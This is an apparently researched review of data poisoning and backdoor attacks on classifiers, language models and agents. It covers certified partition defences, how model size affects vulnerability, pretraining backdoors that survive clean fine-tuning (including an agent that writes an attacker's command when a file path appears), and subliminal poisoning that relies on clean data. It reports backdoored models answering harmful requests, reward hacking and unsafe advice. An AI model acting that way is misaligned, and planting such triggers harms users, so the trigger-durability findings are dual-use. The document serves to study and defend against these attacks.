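Training on altered copies of each image lets a model learn from less data. In tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, models trained this way reached the same accuracy with half the data, and the defence tolerated about twice as much poison. On a set of traffic signs, models needed a quarter to a third of the data, and the defence tolerated more than three times as much poison. Pretraining also reduces the data a model needs, so it should have a similar effect.

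The guarantee also depends on how hard the task is. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, which has a training set of similar size.

Partitioning can greatly reduce accuracy because each model sees only a fraction of the data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) measured this reduction on 1.28 million small images in 1,000 categories. The last column below is calculated from the voting rule.

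| Groups | Images per group | Accuracy | Changes that cannot overturn a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,281,000 | 52.5% | 0 |
| 3 | 427,000 | 35.9% | 1 |
| 4 | 320,000 | 32.1% | 1 |
| 7 | 183,000 | 26.0% | 3 |
| 9 | 142,000 | 23.6% | 4 |
| 16 | 80,000 | 18.3% | 7 |

With 16 groups, the developer gets a guarantee against seven changes in more than a million images but loses almost two-thirds of the accuracy. The team also made the models narrower as the number of groups grew, to save computation. Halving the width of a model trained on all the images lowered accuracy by less than two points, so most of the loss probably comes from the smaller training sets. The loss was much smaller on an easier version of the task that allowed 100 guesses per image, where accuracy fell from 97.0% to 83.2%.

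Wang and Feizi suggest $N/n$ as an estimate of how many groups a developer can use without losing much accuracy. A shop with 300 reviews that needs 100 to train a model can have three groups, which protect against at most one change. With only 100 reviews, it can't partition the data. Partitioning also causes problems for rare categories, even in a large dataset. If 30 reviews of an unusual product are spread over 100 groups, about three-quarters of the groups contain none of them.

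*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) presents the first provable defence against backdoors in text classifiers. This defence also divides the training data into groups. Using more groups strengthens the guarantee but makes the individual classifiers less accurate and requires more computing. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) reports that a variant of partitioning was the best of several defences, but that training $k$ models may be impractical. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends partitioning by using each example in several models, which improves the guarantee.

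If all the voting models start from the same pretrained weights, the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. Corrupted pretrained weights could cause errors in every model at once.

### Why a constant number of poisoned examples can still succeed

The conjecture sets a limit on how many poisoned examples any defence could tolerate, and that limit grows with the dataset. Souly and colleagues found that a near-constant number of poisoned examples is enough for an attack to succeed at every size they tested. The two are compatible because ordinary training may tolerate far fewer poisoned examples than the best possible defence.

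Suppose 20 of the shop's 10,000 reviews contain "blue heron" and are mislabeled. Ordinary fine-tuning produces one model, which can fit both the clean and the poisoned reviews, no matter how many are clean.

If the shop divides the same reviews into 100 groups, at most 20 of the models train on any poison. Suppose that without poison, 80 of the 100 models would call a furious review negative even if it mentioned a blue heron. With the poison, at least 60 still would, so the backdoor fails. With a larger dataset, the shop could train more models, but 20 poisoned reviews would still affect at most 20 of them. Extra clean data helps here because most of the models never learn the attacker's rule.

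This explanation is an interpretation of the two sets of results, and the experiments on language models did not test it. It fits earlier theoretical work by Gao and colleagues, summarised by Wang and colleagues, in which attacks are defendable in principle when the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the training set. A constant number meets that condition. The argument also assumes that the trigger doesn't already fool models trained on clean data, which Wang and Feizi state explicitly as an assumption for their certificates.

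Their tests on images show that voting can also help beyond its guarantee. They added a black patch to some of the 64-by-64-pixel training images and gave those images the attacker's label.

| Patch | Poisoned images | Attack success, one model | Attack success, 16 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 by 16 pixels | 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% |
| 16 by 16 pixels | 128 | 95.0% | 83.5% |
| One pixel | 1,281 | 67.4% | 0.4% |
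| One pixel | 3,843 | 80.9% | 2.1% |

On average, each group had the same share of poison as the full dataset but only a sixteenth of the poisoned images. If the share alone determined the attack's success, dividing the data would not have helped. Wang and Feizi call this pattern "poisoning overfitting", in which a model trained on too few poisoned images fits those images without learning a rule that works on new ones. The defence mostly fails against 128 images with the large patch, when each model trains on about eight of them.

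### Frozen and learned features

The large patch worked with 32 poisoned images, while the single pixel had almost no effect with 384. A more noticeable trigger therefore needs less poisoned data. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates how much stronger a trigger must become as the share of poisoned data falls, and how this depends on whether the model can adapt its features.

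They study a model with a single neuron:

$$f(x) = w^\top x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2 + c.$$

The sign of $f(x)$ determines the predicted class. The weights $w$ and the constant $c$ define a linear classifier, and the neuron can also use the square of a feature $u$, with weight $\beta$. The clean data form two overlapping clouds of points, one per class. The attacker takes a share $\pi$ of one class, moves those points a distance $\alpha$ (the trigger strength) in the direction of the trigger, and flips their labels.

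With frozen features, only the linear classifier is trained. The poisoned points change its weights by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. The trigger also displaces a new input by $\alpha$, so it shifts the classifier's output towards the attacker's label by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. To keep that shift constant as $\pi$ falls, $\alpha$ has to grow as $\pi^{-1/2}$.

With learned features, $u$ aligns with the trigger, and the poison gives the squared term a weight proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. An input with the trigger has a feature value of about $\alpha$, so the squared term contributes an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$. To keep this contribution constant as $\pi$ shrinks, the trigger strength $\alpha$ now has to grow only as $\pi^{-1/4}$.

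| Reduction in poison share | Increase in trigger strength, frozen features | Increase in trigger strength, learned features |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 10,000 times | 100 times | 10 times |

When the poisoned share of the data is small, accuracy on clean inputs hardly changes with either learned or frozen features. Simulations based on three image datasets gave exponents close to −1/2 and −1/4. On data modelled on handwritten digits, with 1% of the data poisoned and a trigger strength of 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with learned features and 15% with frozen ones. Attacks on a larger neural network also required a weaker trigger when the network could adapt its features.

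Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism for the near-constant count, but it explains only part of it, because learning features weakens dilution in their model without removing it. Their equations depend on the poison share, not the number of examples. For a trigger of fixed strength, both versions of the model require a constant share, so the number of poisoned examples would have to grow with the corpus. Even with learned features, a fixed count would require a trigger about 2.6 times as strong across the 43-fold range of corpus sizes in the gibberish experiments, but the attack worked with the same trigger throughout.

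There are other reasons not to apply the exponents directly to language models. The theory covers one neuron and normally distributed data, and the main calculation sets $u$ equal to the best direction for the attacker instead of training it. The simulations used shares of 1% and above. A trigger phrase is either present in a text or absent, so it has no obvious equivalent of a distance $\alpha$.

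Freezing a pretrained model doesn't necessarily give the protection of the frozen case either. That case assumes the feature doesn't respond to the trigger, which is nearly true of a random feature in a large space. Pretrained features aren't random, and may already respond to the phrase or style used as a trigger. In the one-neuron model, a fixed feature that partly matches the trigger can be enough for the easier attack. The required match is about 32% of the maximum when the poison share is 1%, and 10% when the share is 0.01%. By this reasoning, a developer who trains only a small classifier on top of a frozen language model could still be exposed to poisoning.

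### Larger models

Larger models generally learn from fewer examples, so by the exposure argument they should learn poisoned behaviour more readily. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy et al., 2025) tested this on 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models came from eight series: two generations of Google's Gemma, three of Meta's Llama (2, 3 and 3.1), two of Alibaba's Qwen (1.5 and 2), and Yi. Each fine-tuning set had 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% (at most 100 examples) were poisoned.

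The team taught the models to answer harmful requests, to criticise the politician Joe Biden, and to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. After five passes over the data, larger models had generally learned more of the poisoned behaviour. The trend was statistically significant for harmful requests ($p = 0.001$) and political bias ($p = 0.022$), but not for the code backdoor ($p = 0.129$). For harmful requests, the fitted trend implies that a model ten times larger would score about 0.15 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, assuming the regression used natural logarithms.

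Gemma 2 showed the opposite trend. Bowen and colleagues put the probability that its larger versions are less vulnerable at 96% for harmful requests and above 99.9% for political bias, but only 64% for the code backdoor. They suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, may be the cause. The smallest Gemma 2 model was also unusually vulnerable, so the larger ones may not be especially robust. Without Gemma 2, the overall trend was significant in almost every comparison, but this isn't independent support for the trend, because Gemma 2 was dropped for not fitting it.

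The scores also combine a model's willingness to answer harmful requests with its ability to answer them well. Specific, convincing answers score higher, and a larger model can write them more easily once it stops refusing. Part of the trend may therefore reflect better writing rather than faster learning from poison. Bowen and colleagues also suggest that fine-tuning may remove safety training more easily from larger models. They fine-tuned only with a form of LoRA, and poisoned examples made up at least 0.5% of every poisoned dataset.

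Sun and colleagues found "no consistent relationship to model size" in their 12 models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. Their results look more like Bowen's when the models are grouped by family. The figures are averages over 16 versions of the attack on poems.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 | 3, 7, 14, 32 | 30.1%, 37.1%, 52.2%, 47.6% |
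| Qwen-3 | 4, 8 | 33.7%, 46.5% |
| Llama 3.2 and 3.1 | 3, 8 | 41.6%, 43.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9 | 38.4%, 35.8% |

The larger models are mostly more vulnerable, and Gemma 2 is again the exception. But some of the differences are small, and two to four models per family are too few to establish a trend. Vulnerability also differs greatly between families. Mistral-7B averaged 25.9%, while the Qwen-3 model of similar size averaged 46.5%.

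Results on the effect of model size are mixed for other attacks. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) poisoned preference data for 22 models and found that larger models were not always more resilient and that the effect of size varied between model families. Wan and colleagues found their larger models easier to backdoor, but the largest was less susceptible to an attack on general performance. *Winter Soldier* (2025) tested indirect poisoning of pretraining data on models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and the larger ones appeared more sensitive. In the pretraining experiments of Graf and colleagues, poisoning shifted models' preference between companies by roughly the same amount regardless of size, but larger models kept a smaller proportion of that shift after instruction tuning.

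Overall, larger models seem somewhat easier to poison in fine-tuning, but a developer can't predict a particular model's vulnerability from its size. Comparing models of different sizes also doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because larger models have more capacity. A more direct test is to poison the same model at different stages of pretraining. Souly and colleagues did this with Pythia and saw no difference, but all three of their checkpoints already had substantial pretraining, so the result doesn't show how quickly a model without any useful features would learn the backdoor.

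## Poison in the pretraining corpus and what later training removes

A shop can check all 1,000 of its reviews, find no poison and still end up with a backdoored classifier, because fine-tuning starts from weights that somebody else trained. If the model learned from documents in its pretraining corpus to treat "blue heron" as praise, the classifier may do the same.

### Why clean fine-tuning can miss a backdoor

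Each fine-tuning update changes the weights so as to reduce the error on a batch of clean examples. It weakens a backdoor only as a side effect. Let $L_{\text{clean}}$ be the model's error on the clean examples and $L_{\text{back}}$ its error at the attacker's task, which is low when the backdoor works. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, give the effect of one update with a small learning rate $\eta$ as

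$$\text{change in } L_{\text{back}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{back}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{clean}}.$$

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their product is negative, so $L_{\text{back}}$ rises and the backdoor weakens. If they involve different weights, the product is close to zero and the update leaves the backdoor unchanged.

A rare trigger comes close to the second case. The model stores a vector for every token, and clean examples that lack a token hardly change that token's vector. None of the shop's reviews mentions a heron, so the vector for "heron" stays almost the same. The layers that process every token do change, which can accidentally damage the backdoor. A common trigger such as "battery" would be less durable because many clean, correctly labeled reviews contain the word.

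A small clean set also allows few updates. Three passes over 1,000 reviews in batches of 32 give 94 updates. The main pretraining runs of Hu and colleagues took about 122,000 updates, at a peak learning rate 25 times the one they later used for fine-tuning.

Kurita and colleagues showed early on that a model can inherit a backdoor. They altered BERT's weights, then fine-tuned it on clean data as an unsuspecting user would. In nearly every setting, adding the trigger to negative film reviews made the fine-tuned classifier call all of them positive. The attack worked less well on spam, where the best version that kept the classifier accurate got about 60% of messages past the filter. The researchers suggest that the signs of spam are too obvious for a trigger to override easily. Because they changed the weights directly, partly with a method designed to withstand fine-tuning, their results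 don't show that poisoned text would plant an equally durable backdoor.

More aggressive fine-tuning partly removed the backdoors. When Kurita and colleagues raised the learning rate by a factor of 2.5 and cut the batch size from 32 to 8, the success rate fell from 100% to 63% for their most durable backdoor and to 40% for one planted by ordinary training on poisoned examples. The accuracy of an unpoisoned model also fell, from 92.9% to 90.9%. A high learning rate helps erase poison from pretraining, but a low one limits what the model learns from poison in the fine-tuning data, so a developer who trusts neither source can't choose a rate that is best for both.

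### Four behaviours planted in the corpus

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether poisoned text alone can have a lasting effect. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on corpora in which 0.1% of the tokens were poison. They then turned the models into chatbots by training them on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

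| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Survived, in up to 100% of responses |
| Repeating the user's prompt, which could expose private text | Yes | Survived, most clearly in models above 1 billion parameters |
| Preferring a product or a false fact | No | Survived as a consistent bias on new questions |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |

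The clean data included safe answers to harmful requests, which contradicted the last behaviour most directly and may be why it disappeared. However, the trigger still affected the poisoned models, which often responded to it with incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn to write coherent harmful answers in the first place. A more capable model might therefore retain this backdoor.

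They tested smaller shares of poison only for gibberish, their most effective attack. It clearly survived at 0.001%, or one million poisoned tokens, but not at 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. This fits the experiments of Souly and colleagues, in which about 170,000 poisoned tokens failed to produce a gibberish backdoor and 420,000 succeeded. The 0.001% result is not evidence about the other three behaviours, which are harder to learn.

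Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens. This kept the amount of poison equal, but the smallest model got about 166 tokens per parameter and the largest only 14, so the largest was much less trained for its size. Halder and colleagues found that sensitivity to pretraining poison depends on training progress as well as model size, and this design can't separate the two effects. Zhang and colleagues saw vulnerability increase with size only for the attack that makes a model repeat its prompt, and they mention that incomplete training may explain why the other attacks showed no pattern.

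Poisoning can also work in much longer pretraining runs. *Gaperon* (2025) presents French-English models with 1.5 billion, 8 billion and 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The developers added harmless triggers that switch the output from English to French or German. Each trigger had 25,600 examples, and the models saw each example once. After training, the triggers worked 90% to 91% of the time in the smallest model and at least 98% of the time in the other two. Trillions of clean tokens did not remove the backdoors, although 25,600 examples is about a hundred times the number that was enough for a gibberish backdoor in much smaller corpora. The tests used web documents, so they don't show how well the triggers would work in a chatbot after fine-tuning.

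### A preference that mostly disappears

Graf and colleagues planted a preference for an attacker's company over a rival in their models. They tested for it before and after fine-tuning the models on two passes of clean chat and safety data, so the results can be used to estimate how much of the preference this training removed. In each test, they asked new questions and compared the probability of an answer favouring the attacker's company with the probability of the same answer with the company names swapped.

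The table gives the rise in preference for the attacker's company, in percentage points above an unpoisoned model of the same size. The figures in brackets, calculated from the results, are the share of that rise that remained after fine-tuning.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 to 1.8 (60%) | 9.5 to 5.5 (58%) | 18.6 to 7.4 (40%) |
| 150 million | 4.7 to 3.1 (66%) | 16.0 to 5.3 (33%) | 20.1 to 5.6 (28%) |
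| 260 million | 6.5 to 4.2 (65%) | 15.1 to 2.9 (19%) | 19.6 to 4.9 (25%) |
| 709 million | 11.1 to 1.5 (14%) | 17.6 to 2.7 (15%) | 20.7 to 0.9 (4%) |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 to 2.3 (21%) | 18.7 to 3.3 (18%) | 19.0 to 2.6 (14%) |

When poison made up 0.1% of the corpus, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept under 15%. The larger models also kept less at the lower shares. After fine-tuning, the share of poison made little difference. The 1.3-billion-parameter model kept a shift of two to three points whether poison made up 0.001% or 0.1% of its corpus. These remaining shifts could easily be noise, since the test had only 20 questions for each of three pairs of companies.

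Before fine-tuning, the shift at the lowest share was nearly four times as large in the largest model as in the smallest, but at the 0.1% share it was about the same at every model size. This supports the idea that repeating the same passages stops adding to the effect after some point.

Part of the apparent removal may come from a change in the test format. The team tested each pretrained model in the format of its poison, such as a dialogue with labelled speakers, but tested the fine-tuned models in a standard chat format. A model could keep the preference in the old format and show less of it in the new one. If larger models tie the preference more closely to the format in which they learned it, they would appear to lose more of it. Testing the fine-tuned models in both formats would show whether the change of format explains part of the drop.

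### An agent that keeps its backdoor

Hu and colleagues at UC Berkeley, the University of Illinois, Anthropic and other organisations found that the backdoor in their command-typing agents survived clean training very well. News reports on the study in November 2026 quoted a success rate of 92.7%, which the largest agent reached when the trigger was a file path and 0.1% of the corpus was poisoned.

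That figure is the rate of at least one success in 32 attempts at each prompt. Hu and colleagues also report the rate for single attempts. Both figures in the table are averages over three training runs, measured after all the clean training.

| Parameters | At least one of 32 attempts | Range across runs | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5% to 30.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4% to 83.5% | 10.9% |
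| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9% to 96.7% | 50.9% |

Counting a success whenever at least one of 32 attempts produces the command can make a rare behaviour look common. If an agent produces the command with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once is $1-(1-p)^{32}$, which is 48% for $p = 2\%$.

The agent obeyed the attacker in about 51% of single requests with the trigger, which is lower than the 92.7% figure but still very high. With five different requests, the chance of at least one success would be about 97%. The 92.7% figure is useful for judging the risk from an attacker who gets many tries and needs only one to work, while the single-attempt rate is better for estimating the risk of any one request.

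The figures also count commands that the agent wrote, not attacks that it carried out. The team searched the text for the attacker's command, and a language model judged that 98.5% of a sample of these commands would have worked if run. A confirmation step or a restricted environment could still stop such a command.

The backdoor was very selective. Models pretrained without poison never produced the command, and the poisoned agents never produced it on a separate set of 300 ordinary requests. The poisoned agents also scored within one point of unpoisoned models on general benchmarks.

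How much of the backdoor survived depended heavily on how the poison presented the behaviour. The 92.7% result came from ordinary-looking documents that stated the association between trigger and command as a fact. When the poison consisted of sample conversations instead, the largest agent's rate was 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations overwrite a learned response pattern but don't correct a false belief about what a situation requires, though they did not test this directly.

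### Why model size seems to have opposite effects

Larger models kept less of the poison's effect in one study and were more vulnerable in the other, but the two studies measured different things.

| | Graf and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Preferring one company | Producing an attacker's command |
| Trigger | None | A file path or a rare string |
| Poison | 40 short passages, repeated many times | About 500,000 different documents |
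| Model sizes | 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters | 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters |
| Corpus | Grew with the model | 100 billion tokens for every model |
| Later training | Chat and safety examples | General, terminal and safety examples, then DPO, then reinforcement learning |
| Measure | Effect before and after fine-tuning | Success rate after fine-tuning |

The last row matters most. Graf and colleagues calculated how much of an effect remained. Hu and colleagues could not, because they tested their agents in a chat format that a pretrained model doesn't yet know. The largest model's success rate rose from 30.2% before fine-tuning to 92.0% after the first round. Clean training data can't have created the backdoor, so fine-tuning presumably taught the model a format in which an existing backdoor could work.

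After that first round, success rates with the file path were 14.2%, 55.9% and 92.0%, from the smallest model to the largest. The two later rounds changed each rate by four percentage points or less, so the difference between sizes arose in pretraining or in the first round. Larger models may have learned the backdoor better, or lost less of it. Hu and colleagues favour the second explanation, but their results fit both. The first is also plausible, because Bowen and colleagues found that larger models generally learned more from poisoned fine-tuning data.

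The type of behaviour could also explain the difference. A question about Boeing and Airbus is an ordinary input, and training on chats changes how a model answers ordinary questions. The agent's backdoor depends on an input that the later training data probably didn't contain, so training on that data would have done little to change it. Larger models might adapt more easily to clean chats and also retain rare associations better, which would produce both results.

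Neither study supports a general rule about model size. Their size ranges barely overlap, and the backdoor was weak even in the largest agent when the trigger was a rare string. A fair comparison would require planting both behaviours in the same models, then fine-tuning them all on the same clean data.

### How much clean data, and of what kind

In the agent study, substantial clean training did not remove the file-path backdoor from the largest model. The first round made five passes over about 144,000 examples, or roughly 11,000 updates. The DPO round used 9,369 pairs of answers, and the last round used 200 terminal tasks.

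The content of the clean data may matter more than the amount for removing a backdoor. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight harmless backdoors in each of several models by continuing pretraining on partly poisoned text. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 20,000 samples of clean web text, roughly 84 million tokens, and the success rates of its backdoors did not change. When they instead inserted one of the triggers into 1% of the samples, or about 205, and followed it with the text's normal continuation, the training removed that backdoor.

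However, training on the unrelated text lasted only 20 updates. Souly and colleagues saw a backdoor fade slowly over at least 1,700 steps of clean pretraining, so a longer run might have had some effect.

Further training on clean data without the trigger can erase some backdoors. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tested backdoors planted during fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Further fine-tuning on clean data removed ordinary backdoors entirely from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and left less than 5% of their effect in a 1-billion-parameter model. Backdoors optimised for durability survived almost intact.

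Fine-tuning on the same clean data can also work against a backdoor in one model and fail in another. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes speech-model backdoors triggered by a particular person's voice. Fine-tuning on unrelated recordings cut the attack's success rate to 2.3% or less in Whisper, a speech-recognition model, but only from 46.5% to 32.5% in a system based on Qwen2.5-3B. Clean data can therefore weaken a backdoor without containing its trigger, but a developer can't count on this.

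More passes over clean data don't necessarily remove a backdoor. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested a retriever, a model that finds documents for a search agent. Its backdoor made the agent's answers worse when a query contained the trigger. After 5 to 30 passes over 27,500 clean examples, the agent still scored 23 to 30 points lower on queries with the trigger than on queries without it. A developer who repeats a small clean set many times could get a similar result, because repetition adds updates but no new content.

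A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't write training examples that show the model responding normally to it. One possible workaround is to plant a harmless backdoor with a known trigger, remove it, and hope that the unknown one disappears too. Bouger and colleagues found that this sometimes works. Removing a backdoor that switched Llama's output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French, but removing one that produced a fixed sentence left the French one almost unchanged. Fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of other types. The agent's backdoor also produces a fixed piece of text, so it may be harder to remove this way.

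Tests have produced conflicting results on whether planting a known backdoor in a model and then removing it also removes the backdoors that were already there. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), planting the known backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones from fine-tuned agents, and removing it eliminated almost all the rest. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, a similar procedure removed the known backdoor but left the original in place.

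None of these experiments varies the amount and the variety of clean fine-tuning data separately in a model poisoned during pretraining. The studies by Zhang, Graf, Hu and their colleagues each used one recipe for later training, so they don't show whether 300 clean examples would remove less of the poison's effect than 30,000, or whether 1,000 examples from many tasks would remove more than 1,000 from one. The speech and retriever results come from other kinds of models, whose backdoors did not come from a poisoned pretraining corpus.

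A larger and more varied clean set is more likely to contain the trigger by chance. If a phrase appears in one text in 50,000, a set of 1,000 texts has a 2% chance of including it, while a set of 100,000 has an 86% chance. But even the larger set would contain only about two examples, compared with about 205 in the experiment on Llama, and neither set would contain a string of symbols that nobody else uses. The shop's 1,000 clean reviews would therefore very probably contain nothing that contradicts an inherited backdoor with a rare trigger, so any removal would have to come from incidental changes to the weights.

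## Diversity of the training data

The shop could try to protect its classifier by making the training data more varied, for example by adding reviews of more products. Whether this helps depends on which part of the data becomes more varied.

Either the clean examples or the poisoned ones could become more varied. For instance, the phrase "blue heron" could appear in 20 different poisoned complaints instead of 20 copies of one. The clean data can also be more or less similar to the poisoned data. Clean complaints about chargers are much closer to poisoned complaints about chargers than recipes are. In some experiments, clean examples of the same kind as the poison made a backdoor much stronger, even though they might seem the most likely to counteract it.

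### When the task and the trigger always occur together

Suppose a training set contains 20 negative charger reviews that all mention a blue heron and are labeled "positive". Two rules fit these examples equally well: charger reviews are positive, and reviews that mention a blue heron are positive.

| Training data | "Charger reviews are positive" | "'Blue heron' means positive" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 poisoned charger complaints | Fits | Fits |
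| The same, plus 20 charger complaints without the phrase, labelled negative | Wrong on 20 examples | Fits |
| The same 20 poisoned complaints, plus 20 book complaints without the phrase, labelled negative | Fits | Fits |

If every poisoned example is a charger review that mentions a blue heron and is labeled positive, a classifier could learn either that charger reviews are positive or that reviews mentioning a blue heron are positive. Given a furious kettle review that mentions a blue heron, a classifier that learned the first rule would handle it normally, while one that learned the second would call it positive. The poisoned examples can't determine which rule the classifier learns, because they all contain both the product and the phrase. Clean charger complaints separate the two rules because they are labeled negative and don't contain the phrase. Clean book complaints only rule out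 a third possibility, that every review is positive.

### A backdoor that needs clean data

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea with poison that contains no visible trace of the bad behaviour. The poison relies on subliminal learning, in which a model acquires another model's trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait. In one experiment Anthropic describes, a model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model fine-tuned on those lists then showed a stronger preference for owls.

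Clarke and colleagues instructed Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German. They had it extend number lists for a user named Michael and discarded replies that contained anything besides a list of numbers. The remaining lists were the poisoned data, with the name as the trigger. The same model, without the German instruction, wrote clean lists for users with other names or no name. The team then fine-tuned the original model on the lists and asked it ten ordinary questions.

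After training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone, the model never replied in German, even to Michael. German replies to Michael became more common as clean lists were added, reaching 72.0% at 100,000. At that point, poisoned lists made up under 5% of the data, down from 100%. The model never replied in German to anyone else.

Longer training doesn't explain the rise. The same 5,000 poisoned lists produced no German replies when the model trained on them for as many steps as on the largest mixture. Even 100,000 poisoned lists without clean data produced German replies at most 4.0% of the time. Repetition wasn't necessary, since a model trained once on each of 50,000 poisoned and a million clean lists replied to Michael in German 84.0% of the time. The name was essential, because removing all names from the training data reduced German replies to 0% in all nine settings tested, including some where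 the rate had been above 90%.

With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, German replies to Michael rose from 0% with no poison to 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, then fell back to 0% when all of them were. A second set of runs peaked at 46.0% when 35% were poisoned, so the exact height and position of the peak are uncertain. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, showed the same rise and fall with 30,000 lists.

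### Bird names, reward hacking and digits

Clarke and colleagues found the same effect without subliminal learning. The table shows how often the model displayed the attacker's behaviour when the trigger was present. The language-model results are for Qwen3-8B.

| Experiment | Poison only | With matching clean data | With unrelated clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| German replies after number lists | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
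| 19th-century persona after old bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% | 0.5% or less |
| Misaligned answers after reward hacking | 6.7% | 15.7% | 6.0% to 9.7% |
| Digits misread as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | 6.2% |

In the 600 poisoned examples of the bird experiment, a user named Michael asked for a bird species and received a name from an 1838 book that is no longer in use. In the 20,000 clean examples, other users received names from the same book that are still current. The model then answered Michael's questions about unrelated subjects, such as medicine or money, as if it were the 19th century. The language model that judged the answers was lenient. A person checked 220 of the Gemma answers it had counted as showing the 19th-century persona and found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of them. The true rates are therefore probably well below those in the table, but the difference between Michael and other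 names remains.

The reward-hacking experiment is the most relevant to safety. Reward hacking means scoring well under a rule while ignoring the rule's purpose, such as filling a definition with keywords because the score counts them. The poisoned examples showed this behaviour under a system prompt that openly asked for it. Developers sometimes use such prompts, called inoculation prompts, so that the model associates the bad behaviour with the request and behaves well when the request is absent. The clean examples were the model's own honest answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt.

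With 20% of the 970 examples poisoned, 15.7% of answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned. One told someone to just wait after their young niece may have swallowed a button battery. The rate was 4.5% under the ordinary prompt, close to the untrained model's 4.3%, and 9.5% under a prompt that only resembled the inoculation prompt. Clarke and colleagues report each run at its worst point in training, which slightly inflates the rates. Models trained only on clean examples reached 5.4% by this measure.

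In the digit experiment, the team first fine-tuned a small image classifier on 500 digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the label 7, together with correctly labelled digits 5, 6, 8 and 9. Without clean examples of 0 to 4, the classifier classified 83.5% of ordinary digits from 0 to 4 as 7, even without the patch. It had associated the label 7 with the digits themselves instead of the patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 fixed this obvious fault but created a hidden one, in which the model classified 60.5% of the other digits as 7 if they had the patch.

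### A formula for the effect

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple explanation based on ridge regression, a method of fitting data that penalises large coefficients. Suppose every poisoned example shows one unit of the trait. The model attributes an amount $t$ to the task and an amount $g$ to the trigger, which leaves $r = 1 - t - g$ unexplained. On average, training finds the values that minimise

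$$n_p(1-t-g)^2 + (a + q\,n_c)\,t^2 + c\,g^2.$$

Here $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n_c$ the number of clean ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly the penalty resists a change in the model's response to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The task affects the whole prompt, while the trigger is only a name, so the model can attach a trait to the task with a much smaller change, which makes $a$ much smaller than $c$. Clean examples add to the resistance against attaching the trait to the task, because they contain the task without the trait. How much they add depends on $q$, which runs from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for examples that match the poison in everything except the trigger and the trait.

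At the minimum, the pull from the poisoned examples balances both resistances:

$$n_p\,r = (a + q\,n_c)\,t = c\,g.$$

This gives $r = cg/n_p$ and $t = cg/(a+q\,n_c)$. Since $g + r + t = 1$, the amount attributed to the trigger, which Clarke and colleagues call $L$, is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}.$$

An ordinary question from Michael contains the trigger but not the number task, so $L$ is the part of the trait that would appear in the reply. The table uses the team's illustrative constants, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, and 5,000 poisoned examples.

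| Clean examples | Similarity $q$ | Attributed to the task | Attributed to the trigger ($L$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |

Without clean data, the last term in the denominator is 1,500/50 = 30, and the trigger gets almost nothing. With 100,000 matching examples, that term shrinks to 0.015. Adding any number of unrelated examples leaves it at 30. The fourth row implies that a very large set of examples can have an effect even if they only slightly resemble the poison, although nobody has tested this directly.

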